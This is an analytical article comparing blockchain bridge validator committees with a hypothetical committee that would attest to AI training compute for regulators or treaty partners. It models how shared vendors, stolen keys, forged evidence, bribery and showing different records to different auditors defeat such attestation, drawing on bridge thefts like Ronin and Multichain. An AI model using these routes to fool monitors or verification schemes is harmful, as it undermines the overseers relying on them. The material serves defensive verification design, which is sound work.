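# Bridge Validator Committees as a Precedent for Attesting AI Training, and What Happens When Members Share a Vendor

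## What a bridge committee does, and what an AI training committee would do

A blockchain, such as Bitcoin or Ethereum, is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly and no single owner can alter. Each blockchain is a separate record, so a token on one does not exist on another. A bridge releases or creates assets on one blockchain based on evidence of an event on another. In many bridges, that evidence comes from a committee, a fixed group of attesters whose combined signatures the receiving blockchain accepts as proof. Bridge operators call this group the validator set.

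A regulator of advanced AI, or a state that has signed an AI agreement with a rival, has a comparable problem because it cannot see inside a foreign developer's data centre. Several research proposals would have auditors or hardware devices attest to how much computing a training run used, or to where a finished model came from. Bridge committees have made similar attestations for years, with large sums at stake, and thieves have repeatedly got false statements past them. Whether an AI committee would fail in the same ways depends first on how similar the two jobs are.

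### One transfer, step by step

Suppose Alice holds ten tokens on chain A and wants to use four of them on chain B. *Hedge Funds on a Swamp* (Azad, Xu et al., 2025) splits a transfer like hers into source-chain, off-chain and destination-chain stages.

On chain A, Alice sends four tokens to the bridge's smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and holds assets under fixed rules. After chain A confirms the transaction, the contract locks the tokens. Ignoring fees, Alice now has six tokens left, the contract holds four, and nothing has changed on chain B.

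In the off-chain stage, committee members use ordinary servers to run software that watches chain A for deposits. The *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) from LayerZero Labs, the company behind the LayerZero bridging protocol, describes the usual sequence. A member's server queries the state of chain A through one or more RPC nodes, which are servers that answer such queries. It waits until the deposit is final, meaning that chain A is very unlikely to reverse it, then signs a hash of the message, a short string that changes if anyone alters the message. Only the holder of a private key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it.

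A relay service then carries the message and the signatures to a second contract, on chain B, which checks each signature against its list of authorised signers. If enough signatures are valid, the contract mints four new tokens and sends them to Alice. Some bridges instead send tokens from a reserve on chain B. If Alice later wants her original tokens back, the bridge destroys the four new tokens, the committee attests to that, and the contract on chain A releases the original four.

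The procedure is meant to ensure what Azad and colleagues call causality: every mint on chain B must match exactly one earlier lock on chain A, and every lock must match exactly one mint. If the contract mints four tokens with no lock behind them, there are more claims than locked tokens, and the last holders to redeem get nothing. The contract on chain B checks only the signatures, so the rule depends on the signers reporting correctly.

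### Why someone has to vouch for chain A

The computers that maintain chain B check only chain B's transactions, so they can't tell whether Alice locked anything. Somebody has to report it to them, as *Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026) points out, and the bridge's builder has to decide whose report counts. *SoK: Communication across distributed ledgers* (Zamyatin et al., 2021) proved more generally that no protocol for communication between blockchains can work without a third party its users trust, contrary to what many people working on blockchains had believed.

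According to *A Survey on Blockchain Interoperability* (2020), the third party can be centralised or decentralised, and the ledgers' own consensus can fill the role. Some bridges rely on that consensus by running a light client, a contract on chain B that checks cryptographic proofs drawn from chain A's own record, so they need no outside signers. A committee is therefore a design choice, often made to save computation. The bridge protocol Wormhole uses a committee of 19, and one of its stated reasons for this design is that checking advanced cryptographic proofs on a blockchain often takes too much computation.

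*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, distinguishes trust, a choice one makes about another system, from trustworthiness, a quality of that system. The list of signers in a bridge contract records a choice to trust them, but the contract contains no information about whether they are trustworthy.

### Thresholds, keys and parties

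An attestation is a signed statement that something happened or that a machine is in a stated condition. Under an M-of-N threshold, a claim is accepted once M of the committee's N members have signed it. Wormhole's committee consists of 19 established validator companies, called Guardians, and 13 of them must sign.

A threshold has to provide both safety, meaning that the bridge accepts no false claims, and liveness, meaning that true claims get through. With a 13-of-19 threshold, an attacker needs 13 signatures to pass a false message, while seven Guardians who are offline or unwilling to sign can block a true one. In general, in an M-of-N committee, M members can pass a false claim and N − M + 1 can block a true one, so raising the threshold improves safety but reduces liveness. The relay service affects only liveness. In the LayerZero design, an attacker who takes over the relay can delay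 messages and take fees but cannot forge an attestation, because the relay has no signing keys.

Safety then depends on the honest-majority assumption, which is that too few members will be dishonest or compromised to reach the threshold. The threshold need not be a bare majority; Wormhole's is two-thirds. AI proposals already make the same assumption. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme in which a committee checks AI training, assumes that a majority of the committee is honest and does not cover attacks that corrupt a majority.

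A contract determines a majority by counting keys, but one party, meaning one person or organisation, may hold several keys. In LayerZero, services called Decentralized Verifier Networks (DVNs) attest to cross-chain messages, and each application chooses which DVNs must approve its messages. LayerZero Labs runs its own DVN as a committee of authorised signers, but it holds all of the signers' keys. An application that requires only this DVN therefore has a committee of one party, however many signatures the DVN collects. Requiring two DVNs under separate control makes it a committee of two parties, and an attacker must compromise both at once.

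Even separate parties may not be independent. Ahmadvand and colleagues warn that distinct blockchain addresses do not establish independence, and they say assessors should ask whether verifiers share an organisation, an infrastructure account, an upstream provider or the software that reads the source chain. A shared vendor is a supplier of hardware, cloud services, data, software or AI models on which several members depend. An outage or break-in at a shared vendor could make several members fail at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

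A proof can also have more signatures than the event had direct observers. On some chains, only some of Wormhole's Guardians watch events directly, and the others wait for that group to agree before adding their own signatures. In Wormhole's example, seven of a chain's nine observers must agree, and the final proof still has 13 signatures. Wormhole acknowledges that the observation layer for such a chain "depends on fewer nodes". Seven observers who lied or were deceived could therefore be enough to obtain all 13 signatures.

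### An imagined committee for AI training

No committee of this kind attests to AI training today. The design described here combines parts of several proposals, none of which contains all of it. Current policy requests are more modest. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, for instance, asks each frontier developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review. A single reviewer's opinion would be enough, with no threshold of signatures to meet.

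Suppose two rival states agree to limit the size of training runs, and a developer in one of them plans to train a model on 20,000 chips for four months. The developer first declares the run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) builds its framework on such declarations. It calls the party whose computing is examined the Prover and the party that examines it the Verifier. The declaration covers the model, its data and code, and the clusters that the Prover owns and uses.

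A committee of seven then sets to work, and five must sign. Some members are inspectors on the staff of an international body, like the verification authority in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). Others are audit firms. They have several instruments:

- Chips with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor, sign reports of which code they are running.
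- A device at the edge of the data centre hashes and timestamps all the traffic in and out. The developer must show later, on request, that the declared work matches these records. This is the design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026).
- The developer saves snapshots of the model at intervals, with a note of the data used in between, and auditors replay some of the segments to see whether the results are consistent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this method.

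If five members are satisfied, they sign the statement, which might give the total computing used, the type and size of the model, and the safety tests completed. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes these among the items such a regime would attest. The rival state, which has never seen the data centre, checks the signatures and keeps to its own side of the agreement.

| | Bridge committee | Imagined AI training committee |
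|---|---|---|
| Event attested | A lock or burn of tokens on chain A | Computing used, model type and size, tests completed; also that no undeclared training took place |
| Who observes it | Members' servers, sometimes only a subset of them | Inspectors, audit firms, monitoring devices |
| Instruments | Full nodes and RPC nodes | Chip reports, traffic records, replayed training segments, site visits |
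| Who relies on it | A contract on chain B, which pays out automatically | A regulator or rival state, which can ask for more |
| What a false attestation gains | Other people's assets, or tokens with nothing behind them | A prohibited model, while others hold back |
| Later detection | Comparison of minted with locked tokens | Re-examination of stored records, if these are genuine |
| Later reversal | Difficult once funds have left | Difficult once copies of the model exist |

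The two cases differ most in the event being attested. Alice's deposit is recorded on a public ledger, where anyone who doubts the committee can look it up. A training run leaves no public ledger, and much of what the rival state wants to know is whether certain things did not happen. Baker and colleagues separate the accuracy of a declaration from its completeness. A developer might declare a run falsely, or honestly declare a run that breaks the rules, but might also use declared clusters for undeclared work or keep whole clusters hidden. Checking for such omissions has no close counterpart in a bridge, where members attest to a deposit that did occur. The AI committee's task is harder and its tools are less mature, since many of the technologies that Baker and colleagues describe have yet to be built or stress-tested.

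The gains from deception also differ in how soon they can be used. *Understanding Verification Vulnerabilities in Cross-chain Bridges* (2026) lists unauthorised withdrawals, the minting of unbacked assets and the compromise of privileged operations among the possible results of a bridge accepting false data about another chain. A thief can often profit from these quickly. A developer who deceives an AI committee gains a model or a lead over competitors, which may take months to become useful. That delay leaves time to investigate, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classes audits of declared training runs as a check that catches false declarations after the fact.

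Bridges can limit a loss. Wormhole tracks the supply of its assets across chains and delays suspicious transfers. A rate limit can cap how much leaves in a given period, and an emergency stop can halt everything. In an example from Ahmadvand and colleagues, a bridge has an allowance of $1 million that refills at $1 million a day, and its operators stop it after one hour. The thief gets about $1.04 million, however much the bridge holds. A partial loss has no obvious equivalent when a committee signs once, at the end of a training run. Signing at intervals during the run would be closer to a bridge's limits. An AI training committee does have one advantage, which is that people receive its attestation. A contract pays out once it has five valid signatures, but a government with doubts can request clarification, open an investigation or demand that a cluster pause.

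### Three ways to sign something false

The simplest way to get a committee to sign something false is to control enough of its keys. An attacker may steal them from separate members, or one party may have held most of them from the start, so that a single break-in or dishonest employee is enough. The Ronin bridge required five valid signatures out of nine, and it released its funds to an attacker who had five keys. An AI training committee would be exposed in the same way if one cloud company stored the signing keys of five of its seven members.

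Even when their keys are safe and everyone follows the procedure, honest members can sign a false statement if someone gives them false evidence. In the KelpDAO theft of April 2026, the attacker tampered with RPC nodes that LayerZero Labs' signers used to read the source chain, and the signers attested to a forged message. If all seven members of the AI committee took their computing totals from one manufacturer's chips, a flaw in how those chips report would affect all seven.

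Finally, members can collude by deliberately agreeing to sign something false. Azad and colleagues give the example of validators who approve fraudulent transactions and steal the assets. Auditors might have a similar but less obvious financial motive if they depended on a developer for their fees.

Some bridge losses fall outside this division because no committee member signed anything false. A bug may let an attacker mint tokens without valid signatures, or someone who holds an administrator's key may replace the contract. An official who could waive an AI attestation or change the list of accepted signers would have power similar to that key holder's.

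The contract on chain B cannot distinguish between stolen keys, false evidence and collusion, because each can produce enough valid signatures on a false statement. They require different defences, though. Spreading keys among more parties makes theft harder, but does little against false evidence if the new parties read from the same source. Members with opposed interests, such as rival states, are probably less likely to collude, but they may still buy the same chips. A shared vendor therefore mainly affects the risks of stolen keys and false evidence. Even if the vendor lies deliberately, the members who rely on it have not colluded, because they are deceived too.

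## What the theory of thresholds says about members who fail together

A threshold protects a committee against a stated number of bad members. Most of the theory behind thresholds comes from distributed computing, the study of how separate computers work together when some break down or send false information. Its oldest results specify how many members may fail. Designers who attach probabilities to those numbers usually assume that members fail independently, and a shared vendor undermines that assumption.

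### Where the two-thirds rule comes from

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around a city who communicate only by messenger. A commander sends the lieutenants an order to attack or retreat, and some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

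Three generals cannot manage this if one of them is a traitor. Suppose lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but lieutenant 2 reports hearing "retreat". Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, because he receives the same messages in both cases. He has to attack, since the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, if lieutenant 2 hears "retreat" from the commander, he has to retreat, whatever lieutenant 1 reports. A traitorous commander can therefore split two loyal lieutenants. Lamport and colleagues extended the result to larger armies by having each of the three generals simulate up to a third of the army. If 3m generals could cope with m traitors, three could cope with one, which is impossible. Coping with m traitors therefore takes at least 3m + 1 generals, so more than two thirds must be loyal.

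This bound applies when a sender can say anything and deny it later. If generals sign their messages and nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, a commander who issues two different orders leaves proof. Lamport and colleagues showed that agreement is then possible with any number of traitors. Bridge committees use signatures, but a high threshold still serves to stop a committee from issuing two contradictory statements.

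Any two groups of M members drawn from a committee of N share at least 2M − N members. With nine members and a threshold of five, two groups may share only one. A dishonest AI developer could then show one training record to four auditors and a different record to four others, and a corrupt ninth member could sign both, giving each record the five signatures it needs. With a threshold of six, the two groups share at least three members, so two corrupt members are not enough to get both records approved. *Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) gives the general rule for signed data stored on n servers, of which f may be faulty. It requires that n be greater than 3f and that each group have at least (n + f + 1)/2 servers. Wormhole, with 19 Guardians and a threshold of 13, has the smallest committee and threshold that this rule allows for six faulty Guardians.

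If contradictory statements are not a concern, the requirement is weaker. To resist forgery by f bad members, a committee needs a threshold M greater than f. If it must also keep working when those f members refuse to sign, the remaining N − f members must be enough to reach M. Together these conditions require N ≥ 2f + 1, so a five-of-nine committee can resist forgery by four bad members and keep working if they refuse to sign. Raising the threshold to seven would let three members block a statement.

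None of this helps if honest members start from bad information. Lamport and colleagues point out that majority voting is reliable only if all the working processors use the same input. If the input device is faulty, an agreement procedure can ensure that every processor uses the same value, but it can't make the value correct. For important inputs, they recommend several separate devices, such as more than one radar in a missile defence system. A committee whose members all read one RPC node lacks that protection.

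### Nine members and their vendors

Suppose a committee of nine accepts a statement once five members have signed it. Over a year, an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each member, and success against one makes no difference to the others. Junqueira and Marzullo, in *Synchronous Consensus for Dependent Process Failures* (2003), describe the standard calculation for independent failures. The chance of compromising exactly k members is C(9,k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(9−k), where C(9,k) is the number of ways to choose k members from nine. The attacker needs five or more:

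- Exactly five: 126 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95⁴ = 0.000032071
- Exactly six: 84 × 0.05⁶ × 0.95³ = 0.000001125
- Seven or more: 0.000000026

The total is 0.0000332, or about 1 in 30,000.

Now suppose all nine members also depend on one vendor, and the attacker has a 1% chance of compromising that vendor and, through it, every member. In the remaining 99% of cases, the members face the same separate risks as before. The chance of forgery becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0000332 = 0.01003, or about 1 in 100, which is about 300 times the chance without the shared vendor. Raising the threshold from five signatures to seven would reduce the risk to about 1 in 39 million if the members were independent, but with the shared vendor it stays at about 1 in 100 even if all nine must sign.

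Using three vendors, each serving three members, is better. If each vendor has its own 1% chance of compromise, there are three cases to add up:

- No vendor falls, with probability 0.99³ = 0.9703. The attacker needs five of the nine members, as before, which contributes 0.9703 × 0.0000332 = 0.000032.
- One vendor falls, with probability 3 × 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.0294. The attacker already has three signatures and needs two of the other six members. The chance of getting them is 1 − 0.95⁶ − 6 × 0.05 × 0.95⁵ = 0.0328, which contributes 0.000964.
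- Two or three vendors fall, with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298. The attacker has at least six signatures, so forgery is certain.

The total is 0.00129, or about 1 in 770. Three quarters of it comes from the case in which one vendor is compromised. Compromising a single vendor is not enough to pass a false statement in this committee, but the attacker then needs only two ordinary break-ins to do so.

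The three vendors may also share something, such as a software library. If a flaw in the library gives the attacker all three vendors with probability 0.1%, the chance of forgery is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.00129 = 0.00229, or about 1 in 440. At 1%, it is about 1 in 89, slightly worse than for the single-vendor committee, because each vendor's separate risk adds to the shared one. Adding vendors cannot bring the risk below that of a flaw they all share.

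| Arrangement of the five-of-nine committee | Chance of forgery |
|---|---|
| No vendor risk | 1 in 30,000 |
| Nine vendors, one per member | 1 in 13,000 |
| Three vendors, three members each | 1 in 770 |
| Three vendors with a 0.1% common flaw | 1 in 440 |
| One vendor for all nine | 1 in 100 |

In the committees with one, three or nine vendors and no common flaw, every member has the same total risk, 5.95%. An assessor who examined the members one at a time would find no difference between these committees, although their risks of forgery differ by a factor of 130.

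Raising the three-vendor committee's threshold to seven signatures lowers the chance of forgery to about 1 in 22,000, but an outage at any one vendor then stops the committee, because only six members can still sign. No threshold can both stop two corrupt vendors, who control six signatures, and keep the committee working when one vendor is down.

### Two shortcuts

Reliability engineers, such as those who assess nuclear plants, often use a simpler description called the beta-factor model. In this model, a fraction β of each component's failure probability, p, comes from causes that disable every component at once, and the rest is independent. For a committee, the chance of forgery is then roughly βp plus the binomial sum from the first example, with (1 − β)p in place of p.

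With p at 5% and β at 10%, the shared part is 0.005 and the independent part is 0.00002. The chance of forgery is about 1 in 200, compared with 1 in 30,000 when β is zero. Even with β at 1%, the chance is about 1 in 1,900. The single-vendor committee above is a case of this model, with p at 5.95% and β at about 17%.

The model is useful when a shared cause affects every member, but misleads when it affects only some. In the three-vendor committee, 17% of each member's risk also comes from a vendor, so an analyst who sets β at 17% will get 1 in 100. One who counts only causes that affect all nine members will set β at zero and get 1 in 13,000. The correct figure, 1 in 770, is far from both. The main term, βp, also does not depend on N or M, so the formula is little help in choosing them. An engineer who estimates β from records of accidental faults has no reason to expect the same fraction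 from an attacker who picks targets.

Another shortcut comes from statistics. Suppose N members each make a judgement, and the average correlation between any two members' errors is ρ, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are always the same. Averaging the nine judgements reduces random error as much as averaging this many independent ones:

Effective committee size = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

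If ρ is 0.25, a committee of nine has an effective size of 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.25) = 3. Adding members with the same correlation helps little, because the effective size can never exceed 1/ρ, which is four here. The formula suits a panel of reviewers who score many items, since researchers can measure how often they make the same mistakes.

Effective size is much less suitable for rare disasters. Suppose the vendor that serves all nine members has only a 0.1% chance of compromise. The correlation between any two members' failures is then about 0.019, and the effective size is 7.8, which is close to nine. But the chance of forgery is about 1 in 970, or 31 times higher than without the shared vendor. Effective size understates this risk because the average correlation mostly reflects ordinary years when the vendor is sound, while forgery depends on the rare year when the vendor is compromised.

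### Replacing the threshold with a list

A threshold treats every group of five members alike. Beerliová-Trubíniová, Fitzi and colleagues note in *MPC vs. SFE* that some coalitions are more likely than others in practice, and a threshold cannot express this difference. The theoretical fix is to list the sets of members that may fail together. Cryptographers call this list an adversary structure, and an attacker might control every member of any one set in it. The threshold assumption is the special case in which the list contains every set of f members.

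Malkhi and Reiter call the same kind of list a "fail-prone system". One reason they give for using one is that servers with identical hardware and software may be vulnerable to the same break-in. Such a list can easily represent a shared vendor as one set containing all its customers.

The classical bounds have counterparts for lists of which members might fail together. The requirement that fewer than a third of the members be bad becomes the requirement that no three sets on the list together include the whole committee. Fitzi and Maurer, in *Efficient Byzantine agreement secure against general adversaries* (1998), credit Hirt and Maurer with the result that this condition is necessary and sufficient for agreement. Earlier protocols could require work that grew exponentially with the number of members, and Fitzi and Maurer found one that avoids this, even when the list is extremely long.

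A weaker condition requires only that no two sets together cover the committee. Hirt and Maurer use both conditions in *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation* (2000). A committee that only signs attestations must still meet the weaker one. Suppose two sets on the list together cover everyone. If the first set goes offline, the remaining members must still be able to sign true statements. But they all belong to the second set, so an attacker who controlled that set could sign false ones.

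In the nine-member example, no rule for counting or combining signatures can protect the single-vendor committee, because its list of sets that could fail together has to include a set of all nine members. With three vendors, the list contains three sets of three. Any two of these sets cover only six members, so a suitable rule can resist forgery by one vendor's customers and survive that vendor's outage. But all three sets together cover the whole committee, so no rule can provide the stronger guarantee against contradictory statements.

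A fourth vendor would change this. For groups that fail as a whole, Malkhi and Reiter choose one or more members to represent each group and treat the group as a single unit. The nine members might be divided among four vendors in groups of three, two, two and two, and a statement would need signatures from the representatives of three groups. Any two sets of three groups have at least two groups in common. If at most one vendor is bad, at least one of those shared groups is sound, and its representatives will not sign contradictory statements.

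A stricter signing rule can also reduce the risk of forgery without changing the vendors. Suppose the three-vendor committee still requires five signatures, but at least two must come from each of two vendor groups. An attacker who has compromised one vendor then needs two members from the same remaining group, rather than any two of the other six. The chance of getting them falls from 0.0328 to 0.0144, and the overall chance of forgery falls from 1 in 770 to about 1 in 1,340. If one vendor has an outage, the other six members can still satisfy the rule. The remaining risk includes the 0.000298 chance that two or more vendors are compromised, which no rule can remove if it lets the committee survive one vendor's outage.

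Junqueira and Marzullo connect these lists to probabilities. They define a core as a minimal set of members whose chance of all failing together is low enough to meet a reliability target. Suppose the target for the three-vendor committee is a chance of at most 1 in 1,000. Three members who use the same vendor have a 1 in 99 chance of all being compromised, so they do not contain a core. Three members who each use a different vendor have a chance of 0.0595³, or about 1 in 4,700, so they form one. The strength of three signatures as evidence therefore depends on whether the signers share a vendor.

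The approach can also save resources. Junqueira and Marzullo describe six computers: two robust ones at separate sites, and four in one room that fail together. If the designer considers only the number of failures, the system must allow for five, and reaching agreement may take five rounds of messages. Knowing which computers fail together lets the designer use just the two robust ones and one from the room, which need at most three rounds.

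Working out the cores from failure probabilities is computationally hard in general. It is easy when each member has one relevant attribute, which Junqueira and Marzullo call a colour, and members of the same colour fail together. Real attesters have several attributes, including a chip maker, a cloud provider and a supplier of audit software, which makes the problem hard again. This hardly matters for a small committee, because nine members have only 512 subsets and a computer can check them all.

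Users can learn from the published list which failures the committee can survive, but Malkhi and Reiter observe that attackers can also learn which ones it cannot. They designed a system for unsigned data in which users do not need to see the list, but it needs at least 5f servers to cope with f faulty ones, while the ordinary version needs more than 4f.

### Bribery and deterrence

Collusion needs a different calculation because members choose to take part. An attacker who needs M signatures will bribe the M members with the lowest prices. If b₁ is the lowest price, b₂ the next lowest and so on, bribery is profitable when the prize V is greater than b₁ + b₂ + … + b_M. A member's price should reflect what it stands to lose, such as future fees, a deposit or its licence, along with any moral reluctance.

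Suppose five of the nine members would each sign a false statement for $2 million, and the other four would refuse any sum. Corrupting a five-of-nine committee would then cost $10 million, however honest the other four are. If the threshold were six, nobody could buy a false statement from the committee. The four honest members could also block a true statement, although they have no reason to.

Adding up the members' bribe prices can overstate the cost of an attack. A member that expects the false statement to pass anyway will lose its future fees whether or not it signs, so it may accept a smaller bribe. The attacker may also be able to spend less by bribing insiders at the vendors instead. If an insider at each of the three vendors would sell access for $3 million, the attacker could get six signatures by paying two of them a total of $6 million.

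The prize is easier to estimate for a bridge than for an AI committee. A bridge's locked assets set a rough limit, but a government may value a prohibited model for military or political benefits that have no market price.

A second calculation concerns the chance of getting caught. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, study participants who will cheat if they can avoid detection, which they think describes many commercial, political and diplomatic settings. They do not require a protocol to make cheating impossible. Instead, honest participants must detect an attempt with at least a stated probability, the deterrence factor. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies the idea to rival states that agree to limit AI. Cheating is deterred when

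probability of detection × penalty > expected gain

If a violation is worth $100 million and the chance of detection is 50%, the penalty must be more than $200 million. At a 10% chance of detection, it must be more than $1 billion. These figures assume that the cheater keeps the gain after getting caught. In the strictest version of Aumann and Lindell's definition, a cheater who gets caught learns nothing and so gains nothing. A penalty of just over $100 million would then be enough at a 50% chance of detection. An AI developer that has already copied a prohibited model is closer to the first case.

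Cankaya argues that a cheater who must stay hidden is much easier to defend against than one who attacks openly, because a single detection exposes the hidden cheater. If each of 20 violations has an independent 10% chance of discovery, for instance through random audits, the chance of catching at least one is 88%. But this calculation, like the one for committee members, depends on the assumption of independence. If one flaw in a vendor's monitoring device hides all 20 violations, further checks with that device won't detect any of them.

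A shared vendor also makes it easier to deny responsibility. Cankaya notes that a failed check might result from cheating, a random hardware error or a fault in the software that evaluates the evidence, and that deterrence weakens if the cheater can plausibly blame a malfunction. A member that deliberately signed a false statement could claim that the vendor had deceived it, and the claim would be hard to disprove if other members used the same vendor. *Calling Out Cheaters* offers a partial remedy for cryptographic protocols by giving a participant that detects cheating a certificate it can show to a judge. Dishonest participants cannot fabricate a certificate against somebody innocent. Because public proof is likely to increase the penalty, a lower probability of detection may be enough to deter cheating.

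This kind of deterrence depends on someone honest who can detect the attack. If every member of a committee colludes, detection has to come from outside the committee. The threat of exposure also deters some attackers more than others. A state that wants to remain in an agreement has reason to fear exposure, whereas a bridge thief usually expects the theft to become public and relies on staying anonymous or beyond the reach of the law.

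### Where the numbers and the list would come from

The 5% and 1% in the nine-member example are assumptions, and good estimates are hard to obtain. Even ten years without a known breach rules out only annual risks above about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An attacker who learns that one vendor serves all nine members also has reason to spend far more on attacking that vendor than on attacking any single member, so an estimate based on the vendor's past may be too low.

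An error in the list can matter more than an error in the probabilities. If each member's risk is 10% instead of 5%, the chance of forgery in the independent committee rises from 1 in 30,000 to about 1 in 1,100. Overlooking a single vendor that serves every member, with a risk of only 1%, leaves out a 1 in 100 chance of forgery. Malkhi and Reiter take the list as an assumption. Junqueira and Marzullo assume that somebody has supplied the cores, but they point to techniques from safety-critical engineering for finding them, such as fault tree analysis, in which engineers work backwards from a failure to the events that could cause it.

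That method works best when engineers have the full design in front of them, as they might for an aircraft. Members of an attestation committee can name the firms they pay directly, but may not know those firms' suppliers. Two members with different cloud providers may never learn that both providers rely on the same component.

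## What the record of bridge thefts shows about shared control

Designers rarely know in advance which committee members would fail together. Bridge thefts reveal some of this afterwards, because investigators can often work out how a thief obtained enough signatures. Ahmadvand and colleagues catalogue 72 bridge incidents from June 2021 to July 2026, with reported losses of $3.52 billion. These include a few near misses, in which somebody found a flaw or stopped an attack before any money was stolen. The researchers had AI agents gather reports from hack databases and security firms, then rechecked each amount and cause against the original sources.

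### Code bugs and failures of set-up

The catalogue classifies each incident by whether the bridge's code worked as intended. If a bug let the attacker do something the code should have refused, the incident counts as a code failure. If the code worked and the attacker exploited how people had arranged the keys, the threshold or the sources of evidence, it counts as a failure of set-up, which Ahmadvand and colleagues call "security posture".

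| Kind of failure | Incidents | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen quorum (the attacker gets enough signers' keys to meet the threshold) | 11 | $1,095 million |
| Forged evidence (signers approve an event that never happened) | 7 | $318 million |
| Admin keys (the attacker gets or abuses a key that can change the bridge or move its funds) | 10 | $176 million |
| Hijacked website | 1 | $0.2 million |
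| Code bugs | 43 | $1,933 million |

Code bugs cost more than setup failures over the whole period, but since the start of 2023 setup failures have accounted for 88% of losses, or about $855 million against $120 million. That share falls to 87% if flaws in off-chain software count as code, 82% without the $292 million KelpDAO theft of April 2026, or 75% after subtracting recovered funds.

Code bugs still account for most incidents, 25 of the 45 since 2023, but they have cost less. The four largest code failures (Poly Network, Binance's BSC Token Hub, Wormhole and Nomad) all happened in 2021 or 2022 and together cost $1.69 billion. The 15 code failures in the first seven months of 2026 cost about $76 million in total.

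The 88% also doesn't measure shared control, because it includes bridges that never had a real committee, such as HECO, which lost $87 million through a single operator's key. Ahmadvand and colleagues report that in six of the thefts since 2023, one organisation or system held enough of a committee's keys to meet its threshold. Those six thefts account for about $361 million, or 37% of all losses in the period. The 2022 Ronin theft brings the total to about $900 million, roughly a quarter of all losses in the catalogue.

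### Ronin: a permission nobody withdrew

The Ronin bridge connects Ethereum to the blockchain behind the online game Axie Infinity. In March 2022 the game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of the bridge's nine validators, one short of the five needed to approve withdrawals.

*Back to Building*, Ronin's post-mortem, describes how the attacker got the fifth validator's signature. Sky Mavis employees faced constant targeted phishing, and the attacker compromised one of them, reached the company's internal systems and took over its four validators. The fifth validator belonged to a separate body, the Axie DAO. In November 2021 Sky Mavis had asked the DAO for help with a surge of users, and the DAO had authorised Sky Mavis to sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. Three months later the attacker used it, from inside Sky Mavis's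 systems, to obtain the DAO's signature.

A false withdrawal formally needed at least two parties, but in practice one break-in was enough. An assessor who only listed the owners of the nine keys would have missed this, because the DAO did own its key. The assessor would also have had to ask who else could obtain signatures from that key.

The attacker took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a token that tracks the dollar. The catalogue values the loss at $540 million, while Fortune (2022) reported about $622 million. Those totals imply ether prices of roughly $2,960 and $3,440, so the difference probably comes from pricing the ether on different days. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea.

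Sky Mavis had no system for tracking large withdrawals and discovered the theft six days later, when a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether. A false statement about an AI training run might prompt no such report, because no user would find funds missing.

Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that Sky Mavis chose a threshold as low as five of nine because some validators had trouble keeping up with the chain. Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight after the theft. An attacker with its four keys would then have needed four of the other five, but the bridge could have stopped if any two validators fell behind.

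Two days after the disclosure, Ronin named the small validator set as the root cause, and the company later set a long-term goal of more than 100 validators. That diagnosis is only partly right, because it also matters who controls the validators. If nine separate organisations had owned the nine validators, the attacker would have had to break into five of them. Even 100 validators would offer little more protection than one if a single company could sign for most of them.

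### Multichain: several servers in one person's account

Multichain signed its withdrawals through multi-party computation, in which several servers each hold a share of a key and produce a signature together, so no server needs the whole key. The catalogue lists no M-of-N threshold for Multichain, but the threshold would have made little difference because, as The Block reported, the servers ran under the personal cloud account of the chief executive, known as Zhaojun.

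Chinese police detained Zhaojun on 21 May 2023 and confiscated his computers, phones and hardware wallets. The rest of the team lost access to the servers. DL News' *Crypto bridge Multichain says it's ceasing operations* reports that, as a result, the team could not complete a server upgrade and users said their transfers were not arriving. Then, on 6 July, somebody moved about $125 million out of the bridge's wallets. According to Multichain, Zhaojun's sister moved another $220 million to her own wallets to protect it, and the police then detained her too.

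It is still unknown who moved the first sum, and Multichain did not say whether it was the police or a thief. The analysis company Chainalysis, quoted in International Business Times' *MultiChain Abnormal Transfers Have The Markings Of A Rug Pull, Chainalysis Suggests*, thought it looked like "a hack or rug pull by insiders". A rug pull is a theft by the people who run a project. Every explanation offered involves access that one man had held, so the uncertainty matters less for the question of shared control. That concentration of access first stopped the bridge from working, a failure of liveness, and then allowed its funds to be moved out, a failure of safety.

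The Fantom Foundation, whose blockchain used the bridge, sued Multichain and alleged that its user agreement had promised nodes "incapable of one-person control". Multichain did not take part in the case, so the Singapore High Court's *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024) awards damages on facts that come mainly from Fantom, and the judge made no finding on the merits of its claims. If the allegation is right, Multichain promised users a property that they could not check from a valid signature. The security researcher Mikko Ohtamaa told DL News that the dependence on one account or legal entity would have been easy to discover, but that nobody had audited how the bridge was organised, only its code.

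### Force Bridge and Shibarium: validators kept in-house

Force Bridge, which linked the Nervos blockchain to Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain, required signatures from three of its four validators. That is a strict threshold by the standards of the theory, but one company, Magickbase, ran all four. *Force Bridge Incident*, the root-cause analysis on the Nervos forum, traces the June 2025 theft to a routine software upgrade that April. Someone had tampered with the upgrade script so that it installed altered software on several validators. That software leaked three private keys, the number the bridge required, and the thief waited more than a month before using them.

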